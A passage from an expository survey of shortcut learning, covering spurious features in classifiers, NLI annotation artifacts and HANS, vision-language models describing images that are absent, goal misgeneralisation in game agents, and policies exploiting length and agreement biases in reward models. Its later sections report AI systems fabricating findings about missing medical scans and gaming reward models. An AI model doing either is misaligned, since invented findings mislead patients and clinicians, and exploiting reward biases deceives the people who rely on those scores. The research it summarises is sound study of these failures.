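The tint weight rises toward ½ · ln(p / (1 − p)), or 1.10, and never falls. Its share declines only because the border weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t, so the share shrinks roughly as 1/ln t. It would reach 1% only when t is about 10^48. Training slows down this much because once all the margins are large, the exponentials become tiny, which makes the steps tiny too.

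The classifier gets all four points right throughout, because w − v is always positive. It makes errors on new photographs with a misleading tint and a less distinct border. At t = 10, it misclassifies them if the border value is below 0.46, and at t = 1,000 if the value is below 0.17.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause a *statistical skew*. They prove that, when there is no geometric skew, the spurious share falls at a rate of 1/ln t in all their tasks, and more slowly for larger p. The number of examples does not appear in the four-point solution, so adding photographs with the same p would not change it. Copying the exceptions does help, unlike with a geometric skew. If this brings p to 0.5, the tint weight stays at zero from the first step. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also helps because it brings the classifier to the max-margin solution much sooner.

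An experiment with duplicated images isolates this cause in a neural network. The researchers made two copies of 30,000 handwritten digits and added an image channel that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images had neither skew. For a second training set, they duplicated images from the agreeing copy until there were ten agreeing images for every disagreeing one, or 330,000 images in total. Duplicates don't change the geometry, so the two sets differed only in statistical skew. The network trained on the second set lost more accuracy than the one trained on the first when the researchers changed the strength of the added channel and its link with the label.

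They obtained the same result with a ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs where the colour of an added line indicated the type of object. Even the ResNet trained without either skew was not completely robust to changes in the line, so neural networks probably have other reasons to rely on such features.

The researchers also tested a linear classifier on a dataset of people's height, weight and habits, with obesity as the label. In the original data, public transport use was almost unrelated to obesity, and a max-margin classifier gave it almost no weight. When they selected people so that public transport use and obesity were correlated, the weights needed to fit the other features again grew with the size of the dataset, and public transport's share of the weight again fell very slowly.

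The theorems apply only to linear classifiers. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that the spurious feature has no lasting influence on these classifiers in their tasks when neither skew is present. For neural networks, they provide experiments and an informal version of the geometric argument.

### Simplicity bias

The skews explain why a classifier relies on a spurious feature even when it is no simpler than the core feature. If the spurious feature is simpler, the reliance can be much stronger. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a rule needs to separate the classes with that feature alone. One piece is enough for the simplest feature, but a more complex feature needs several because the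 classes alternate in bands along it.

The trained networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature, and randomising all the others did not change their answers. After the researchers removed the simplest feature from the artificial datasets, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex features, so the available data was enough to learn them. Adding more complex features did not reduce the bias toward the simplest one.

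Unlike the 95% datasets of the earlier sections, these datasets contain no exceptions to penalise the shortcut, and more examples of the same kind would not add any. The results do not prove that networks fail to learn the complex features. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks also relied entirely on the simpler of two stacked images, yet last-layer retraining could often recover the harder image.

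In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data, in which features are easy to define. They give a general definition of simplicity bias and show that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

### When a penalty on large weights creates the reliance

Weight decay helps with a statistical skew, but in regression, where the model predicts a number, a similar penalty can make the model rely on a spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse linear regression on inputs with a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as its background. The label depends only on the core part and random noise, but the two parts are correlated. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they keep it, replace the core part with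 an unrelated one, and compute the covariance between the model's prediction and the original label. If the prediction does not depend on the spurious part, this covariance is zero.

Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error without a penalty. It passes this test on average if its solution is unique, which here requires at least as many examples as features. Its weights then equal the true weights plus an error caused by label noise, and this error averages to zero. It can still rely on the background in a particular sample, but this reliance becomes negligible when examples greatly outnumber features.

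*Ridge regression* adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 then cost half as much as a single weight of 1, so it pays to spread weight across correlated features. Consider one core and one spurious feature, both with variance 1 and a correlation of α, and a label that equals the core feature plus noise. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives them the weights

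- core: (1 + λ − α²) / ((1 + λ)² − α²)
- spurious: αλ / ((1 + λ)² − α²)

For a correlation of 0.9, the weights are:

| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A moderate penalty on the weights makes the classifier rely on the spurious feature. A very large penalty removes that reliance, but only by shrinking all the weights, which also ruins the predictions. Bombari and Mondelli prove that in high dimensions, too, the reliance vanishes when the penalty is very small or very large.

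They also derive an upper bound on reliance on the spurious feature, which depends on two properties of the data. One is how much the spurious feature varies when the core feature stays the same. The bound is higher when this variance is small, because the spurious feature is then almost a copy of the core feature. In the two-feature example the variance is 1 − α², which is 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1, the spurious weight is 0.23 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

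The other property is the largest variance of the spurious feature along any single direction. In a plain blue background, many pixels change together, so small weights on all of them add up to a large effect. The researchers regard this as a form of simplicity. They tested its effect on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks by "whitening" the backgrounds, which makes the variance more even across directions. The more they whitened the backgrounds, the less the model relied on them.

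Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, a classifier trained with this penalty relies on the background and would rely on it more if the penalty were slightly higher. As with the blue tint, relying on the background improves performance on held-out data.

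More examples help only up to a point if the penalty λ stays fixed. In high dimensions, ridge regression behaves as if the penalty were somewhat larger than λ. This effective penalty is at most 2λ with twice as many examples as features, and at most 1.11λ with ten times as many. More examples bring it closer to λ but never below it, so the classifier still relies somewhat on the spurious feature unless developers also choose a weaker penalty.

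Large neural networks rely on spurious features even without a penalty, which the results so far do not explain. Bombari and Mondelli therefore study *random-features models*, in which a wide first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns. They prove that such a model behaves like ridge regression with a built-in penalty, even when λ is zero. This penalty is proportional to the number of input features divided by the number of examples. In one of their simulations, with 800 features and 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05. Doubling the examples would halve it, so in this model more data of the same kind do reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

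That theorem requires the first layer to grow faster than the number of examples, and it does not cover networks whose first layer also learns. But in experiments, an ordinary two-layer network also relied on colours and backgrounds when the penalty was close to zero.

### A linear shortcut before an XOR rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* studies a two-layer network in which both layers are trained. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, which is the XOR rule from the example with pairs of genes. The third number is the spurious feature and usually equals the label. The remaining numbers are noise.

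The third number predicts the label by itself, so most examples push its weight in the same direction from the start. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label alone. A neuron can learn the XOR rule only by responding to their combination, and its random starting weights make that response weak. Both features then grow exponentially, but the early push towards the XOR rule is weaker by a factor of about √d, which is 10 for inputs of 100 numbers.

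As in the four-point dataset, this early lead has lasting effects. Once the network classifies the majority with large margins, those examples hardly change the weights, so they provide almost no further training for the XOR feature. The exceptions are too few to compensate. The paper proves that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions as d grows, even when there are enough examples to learn the XOR rule if the spurious feature were absent.

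The proof assumes that as the input length d grows, the proportion of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than 1/ln d. It also assumes that every training step uses new examples, so more examples mean longer training. If the starting weights are very small, the shortcut still dominates after far more examples than the network would need to learn the XOR rule alone. But the theorem covers a limited number of steps, so the network might still learn the XOR rule later.

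For a constant proportion of exceptions, the paper offers simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron. In simulations with enough exceptions, several of the ten neurons began to learn the XOR rule after about 500 steps of 5,000 examples each, or 2.5 million examples. In the simplified analysis, the XOR feature grows at a rate of

2q(1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / q),

where q is the proportion of exceptions. This rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so learning the rule takes several times as long with the rarer exceptions. More examples can therefore help if they include a steady supply of exceptions.

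The simulated networks kept the shortcut even after learning the XOR rule. Some neurons responded to the rule and others to the spurious feature. If larger networks also separate the two, that would help explain why last-layer retraining works, since a new last layer can give more weight to the neurons that carry the core feature.

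## Language and image questions: answering without the evidence

In the XOR simulations, the network learned to use a number that predicts the label by itself well before it learned a relation between two numbers. Many language tasks depend on a relation between two parts of the input. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). If the wording of the hypothesis is enough to predict the label, the model can ignore the premise, just as a binding model can ignore the protein or the molecule.

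To build the two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, paid online workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise they received. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

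The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, many workers added a negation, so "nobody" and "no" indicated contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo caption. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, they often added a reason or purpose, which made the hypotheses longer. No single word was very common, so the classifier had to combine many clues.

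The researchers then called a test pair "easy" if this classifier had labelled it correctly and "hard" otherwise. The best of three leading models, which was given both sentences, was right on 93.4% of SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% of the hard ones. The latter figure is more than twice the chance level, so the model had clearly learned something about the premise. But its overall accuracy of 86.5% depended heavily on pairs that the classifier could label without the premise.

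Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem. If developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in the other two classes and become a clue against contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

A model can also use both sentences and still take a shortcut. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", though it contains all the main words of both. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not, so the rule "full overlap means entailment" was right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions had a negation only in the premise,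 which a model could handle with a second shortcut.

The HANS test contains 30,000 pairs with full word overlap, only half of which are entailments. It covers three versions of the shortcut. The hypothesis uses the premise's words in any order in the first, repeats an unbroken run of them in the second, and repeats a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause, in the third.

The researchers further trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, where it scored 84%. In each of the three versions of HANS, it classified at least 95% of entailments correctly, but it was right on only 16%, 4% and 16% of the other pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It was wrong on every pair whose hypothesis only swapped the subject and the object.

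Difficulty does not explain this pattern. Crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%. BERT probably had the necessary grammar, since earlier work had shown that it can distinguish subjects from objects. Like the Waterbirds networks, it seems to have underused a core feature it had already learned.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, raised BERT's accuracy to nearly 100% on every part of HANS. But when the passive sentences in the added pairs all had the same label, whether entailment or non-entailment, BERT gave that label to all passive pairs, replacing a broad shortcut with a narrower one.

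The problem persists in models of this type. In the experiments of *UNMASK*, an ordinarily trained BERT had 84.6% accuracy on MNLI but only 9.5% on HANS pairs whose sentences share all their words but where the first does not entail the second. *UNMASK* then used product-of-experts training, which gives less weight to examples that a model limited to suspected shortcuts can already solve. Accuracy on these pairs rose to 40% when the suspected shortcuts were single words. When they were features that combine both sentences, such as the ratio of their lengths, accuracy averaged 54% but varied greatly between runs. Accuracy on MNLI fell by less than one percentage point. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) used the same approach on SNLI, and accuracy rose slightly.

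### Few annotators, few sources

Each annotator is an independent source of data, like a hospital in the X-ray studies. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined MNLI and the multiple-choice datasets OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For each dataset, they tested BERT on examples from five groups of annotators who had written none of its training examples, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size.

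The number of annotators overstates the number of sources, because a few people wrote much of each dataset. If a habit runs through all of an annotator's examples, the dataset is worth 1/Σp² independent observations, where p is each annotator's share of the examples. The shares of the five most productive annotators are enough to calculate an upper limit:

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Effective number of annotators | Change in accuracy on unseen annotators, in points |
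|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | at most 75 | −4.6 to +2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | at most 10 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | at most 13 | −23.3 to −12.4 |

Accuracy falls consistently only in OpenBookQA. An unseen annotator may write harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran a further test with the five most productive annotators. They moved 10% to 30% of one annotator's examples into the training data, keeping its size the same. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that annotator's other questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. If the questions were only harder, a few examples would not have closed the gap, so the model must have adapted to the annotator's habits. In MNLI the change was marginal.

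MNLI therefore has enough annotators to average out personal habits, but averaging does not remove the habits they share. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of SNLI's clues to its instructions, in which the sample entailment for two dogs running through a field mentions "animals outdoors". All the workers read the same instructions, so these clues have a single source, however many workers there are. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on examples from annotators who wrote none of the training examples, but such a test would still miss the shared clues.

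Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) asked three language models to write hypotheses, and classifiers could again identify the label without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI. Different language models may therefore not be fully independent sources of hypotheses.

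### Large language models on the same test

Large language models can do this task without training on MNLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. The paper also cites an earlier result of 75% on HANS for GPT-3.5. Its own BERT model, trained on MNLI, scored 52% on HANS. GPT-4o is much larger than BERT, saw far more text, and did not learn the task from MNLI's skewed examples, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. HANS has also been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have seen some of it in training.

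A model can score higher on HANS without understanding the sentences better. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so the model rejected entailment more often. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) treats accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS as the key measure of shortcuts. A model that rejects entailment too often would score well on that half, so researchers need to report accuracy on both halves.

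Word overlap still seems to influence large models. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), the models mostly did better on original metaphor pairs than on paraphrases with less overlap. But accuracy also tended to be lower on longer sentences, so overlap may not be the only cause.

### Describing images that are not there

Vision-language models receive an image and a question about it, but they may also be able to answer from the question alone. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions from 20 fields, such as radiology, astronomy and art, and sent them to models without any image. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that 12 models were tested.

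When an image was missing, the models answered as if they could see it more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call these answers mirages. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

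These rates may be somewhat too high. GPT-5 judged the answers and was instructed to look for any mention of a missing image or any uncertainty. Every other answer counted as a mirage, even if it described nothing visual. The researchers also tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces. In the ordinary chat applications, the models noticed missing images more often, unless the prompt stated that there was an attachment.

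Mirages matter in medicine because an image can fail to upload without anyone noticing. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, using a prompt that mentioned an attachment when no image was attached. The answers gave diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, far more often than normal findings.

### How much of the score survives

The researchers then ran four models on six benchmarks (standard tests) with and without the images. Without images, the models averaged 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. This share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

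This measure does not subtract what guessing would achieve. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that is right on 70% of them with images would keep 71% of its score by tossing a coin. For three multiple-choice benchmarks, the paper gives enough figures to correct for this. MicroVQA covers microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM medicine and MMMU-Pro academic subjects:

| Benchmark and chance level | Model | Without images | With images | Score kept | Above-chance score kept |
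|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 62% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 69% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 78% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 81% | 55% | 35% |

Without images, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its above-chance performance and Gemini 3 Pro about a third. These figures conflict with the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than the images added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images, and the images added 37 points. The paper may have used different runs for the two analyses, but its claim is too strong for these figures.

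Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. Luck explains part of the loss, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions. With the images, the models answered 67% to 73% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so they do use images. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 62% to 15%. A score below chance is possible because the filter had removed every question it had guessed correctly without the image.

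### Three explanations for a correct answer

Suppose a question describes a 60-year-old smoker who coughs up blood, and asks what the X-ray shows. A model might choose "lung cancer" without the X-ray for three reasons:

- The question contains a clue, for example because its writers tend to make the correct option the longest.
- The model has legitimate prior knowledge. Lung cancer is a likely diagnosis for such a patient, and a doctor would consider it too.
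- The model has memorised the test item, because the question and its answer were in its training data.

Only the second reason would help with a new patient, and even then the model would be wrong about smokers who have something else. Two sets of unpublished questions could separate the three:

| New questions, tested without images | Clues | Prior knowledge | Memorised items |
|---|---|---|---|
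| Same writers and procedure | Still help | Still helps | No longer help |
| Different writers and procedure | Mostly stop helping | Still helps | No longer help |

If the questions are equally hard, the drop in accuracy from the published test to the first new set measures the effect of memorisation, and the further drop on the second set measures the effect of the clues. Any accuracy above chance on the second set would mostly come from prior knowledge. Doctors who answer without the images could provide a comparison.

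Asadi and colleagues ran an experiment close to the case in the first row. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a private test set, it outscored every large model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised test items. It probably used clues in the text or learned how common each finding was. But the comparison favoured the small model, which had trained on questions from the same source, and the result does not prove that the large models used the same clues.

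Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions asked without their images. The name adds no medical knowledge, so the gain probably came from memorised items or a familiar style of question.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, clinicians judged how much several benchmarks require images, including two made up of medical cases from the journals JAMA and NEJM. Without images, GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions, but from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions. The clinicians considered most of the JAMA questions solvable from the text, so much of GPT-5's score on them without images may reflect legitimate knowledge.

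The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need the image and whose text contains no obvious clue. GPT-5 was right on 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. On the same questions without images, they changed the answer options:

- Putting the options in a new order lowered GPT-5's accuracy to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. The model may have remembered some positions, though chance could explain part of so small a change.
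- Replacing wrong options with ones from unrelated questions lowered accuracy step by step, to 20.0% when all four were new.

The second result suggests that GPT-5 had used the combination of options, but it does not rule out memorisation. Many of these questions ask only for the diagnosis, so a model could recognise a memorised item by its set of options. The replacement would prevent that too.

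A common control is to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this, GPT-5.1 became less accurate in 23 of 30 MMMU-Pro subjects and more accurate in five. They suspect that a model uses some hidden patterns only when it answers as if an image were present. The instruction may also simply have made the model more cautious. Either way, benchmark designers who rely on this control will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

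Withholding the image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model ignores an image when given one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image and treats matching answers as an approximate sign of a mirage. Matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image, because the image may have confirmed what the question suggested.

Swapping the image is a more direct test. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They conclude that models depend on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

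### Does scale reduce the reliance?

Newer models are better at questions that require the image. On the 175 NEJM questions, accuracy with images rose from 46.3% for GPT-4o to 66.3% for GPT-5. Accuracy without images also rose, from 3.4% to 37.7%, mainly because GPT-4o had usually refused to answer. Refusing lowered its score, although it is the better response to a missing X-ray. Asadi and colleagues likewise found that some new versions produced more mirages than their predecessors.

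By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on MicroVQA with images (69% versus 64%) but less accurate without them (32% versus 45%). It may depend less on clues in the text, or it may decline to answer more often when the image is missing. Companies change much more than size between versions, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. The study of 194 vision-language models, which covered many sizes, found almost no correlation between size and bias.

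*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests why growth alone might not help. Developers usually build these models on a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. That model can answer many questions well from the start, which leaves little error for training to correct by making better use of images. The training data also never include missing or mismatched images. If a model that ignores images already makes almost as few errors as possible, more data of the same kind will not favour one that uses them. The size of the problem varies widely by subject, with images raising accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across ten subject areas.

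In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and planted a correlation between surnames and attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained language models on half of these people, then taught the models to answer "I don't know" about people not in the training data.

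As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data and refused less often when asked about people who were not in it. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. This is good evidence that a tenfold increase in size does not remove the effect, but today's leading models are far larger.

Methods that use the model's uncertainty to detect false answers also failed at high values of ρ. At ρ = 0.9, a guess from the surname is right for at least 90% of strangers, so high confidence in it is reasonable on average. The model is just as confident about the exceptions, so its confidence cannot identify them. Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a model that generalises well will pick up such a correlation. False answers would be easy to detect in a model that only memorised its examples, but that model could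 answer almost no new questions.

The evidence from commercial models is less direct. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 factual questions and measured how often the names in each question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident, and repeated an answer more consistently, when the names appeared together more often. But names also appear together when the answer is true, so this measure mixes real connections with spurious ones. The researchers also tested the detection methods on two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. For the names that appeared together most often, most of the methods were barely better than chance at separating false answers from true ones.

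## Agents and preference models: when a wrong behaviour breaks and when it spreads

An agent is a program that chooses one action after another, so it can follow a wrong rule through a long series of actions, whereas a classifier's shortcut produces one wrong label at a time. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. The reward takes the place of the label, and an agent can associate it with the wrong feature just as a classifier can.

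Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably, even in levels it had never seen. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

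*CoinRun* (2023) trained such an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. The agent may have collected many of these coins only because they happened to lie in its way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the difference of 3.63 points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more often, and adding more such levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere. Mazes required more variation, because an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the training positions covered quite a large region.

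### Losing the skill or keeping it for the wrong goal

An agent in a changed level can die or get stuck, which is a failure of capability, or it can avoid every obstacle and arrive at the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ, the sequence of situations and actions. One explanation is that the agent pursues some reward R, and the other is that it is a mechanism that pursues nothing. Each gives the path a probability, averaged over all possible rewards or all possible mechanisms. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average over its paths,

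p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

An agent with a reward for reaching the end is much more likely to run past every obstacle to the far wall than an arbitrary mechanism is. The distinction matters because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do damage that an incompetent one could not.

We cannot tell exactly which goal an agent has learned from its path alone. Running to the end of a level fits both "move right" and "go to the tall wall", and the researchers needed further experiments to find that "move right" fitted better. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is an error depends on whether the developers cared about the colour or the shape, just as a classifier's purpose determines which features are core.

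A wrong goal can also begin as a useful step towards the right one. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let the agent open more chests. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

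*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training can leave a wrong goal in place. Suppose the coin is out of place in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs to the end gets 55% of those coins by accident. It then misses only 0.45 · 2% = 0.9% of the available reward, so training to maximize average reward can improve the agent very little. The paper proves that a policy with the wrong goal can earn a nearly optimal average reward if the situations that expose it are rare enough. In CoinRun, 2% was evidently not rare enough for the wrong goal to survive training.

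The proposed remedy is to train the agent to minimise its largest expected *regret* in any type of level, instead of optimising the average. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. In the example, regret is 0% in ordinary levels and 45% in levels with a moved coin, so those levels determine what the agent learns, however rare they are. Group DRO treats waterbirds on land similarly. Both methods still need some examples of the exceptions.

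### A few comparisons for a vast number of texts

A program can compute the reward in a video game but not how helpful an answer to a question is, so developers of language models ask people to choose the better of two answers. The developers train a *reward model* on these choices to score any answer. They then use its scores as the reward when they train the language model, which in this role is called the policy.

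Labels are scarce because a person has to read both answers, and the choice between them provides at most one bit of information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 fragments, so even a million comparisons cover almost none of them. The reward model therefore has to score new texts by their features. One of these is length, and because the two answers differ in length in nearly every pair, almost every comparison is also evidence about length.

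*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person chooses the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and length is the only feature the reward model uses. The best fit then gives longer answers a bonus of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. People may choose longer answers because they are more complete, but the reward model will also give the bonus to an answer that is longer only because it repeats itself.

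The paper lists several such surface features and ways to measure them. It measures length in characters, counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and calculates how much of the answer's wording overlaps with the question. Word overlap was also the shortcut that HANS exposed in BERT.

Recent reward models still show these patterns. On the RewardBench 2 test, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a correlation between score and answer length of 0.37 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. These correlations alone don't prove a shortcut, since better answers may really be longer. *SteerRM* (2026) cites clearer evidence from RM-Bench, where many reward models did hardly better than chance on the hard comparisons, which control for style.

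### What optimisation does to a small bias

A reward model with a small bias can still agree with people on most held-out comparisons. The trouble grows when developers train a policy to obtain high scores. They usually subtract a penalty, β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) · e^(score / β).

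Suppose the starting model gives long and short answers equally often, and they are equally good. With the bonus of 0.41 for long answers, the policy changes as follows:

| Penalty β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Training has turned a mild preference in the comparisons into a near-certainty in the policy. This calculation assumes that training finds the best policy, which real training only approximates, but experimental results are consistent with the calculation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which such training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

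The policy also changes the data that the reward model scores. The human comparisons contained short and long answers of varying quality. After training, nearly all answers are long, so length no longer indicates which is better. The X-ray models' shortcut failed only when they were used at a new hospital, whereas here optimisation itself creates the out-of-distribution data. Developers who watch only the score will not see the failure, because the score rises with length.

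*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews the remedies. Developers can balance the comparisons so that long and short answers win equally often. ODIN trains a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output before training the policy. Crome adds artificial pairs that teach the reward model to distinguish real improvements from changes of style. Averaging several reward models reduces how much the policy exploits their errors but doesn't stop it, because models trained in similar ways often share errors.

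Most of these methods remove one known bias, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that the policy then exploits others. The paper identifies agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. Long answers may also tend to have these features. If a reward model can no longer use length, the features still predict part of what length predicted, so training can push the policy harder toward them.

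Removing a bias can also remove something people want. The same paper cites a test of two corrections, balanced data and a model with separate outputs. Both reduced the link between score and length, but they matched human choices less often overall and failed more than twice as often where people preferred the longer answer. A correction also may not work on new data. In *One Bias After Another*, a length correction applied to out-of-distribution data raised the Allen Institute model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44.

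### Bad conduct that did not stay in its domain

Most of the shortcuts described so far lost their accuracy on new data, but systematically wrong behaviour can generalise. In experiments with language models, training a model to do one thing badly also made it do other things badly.

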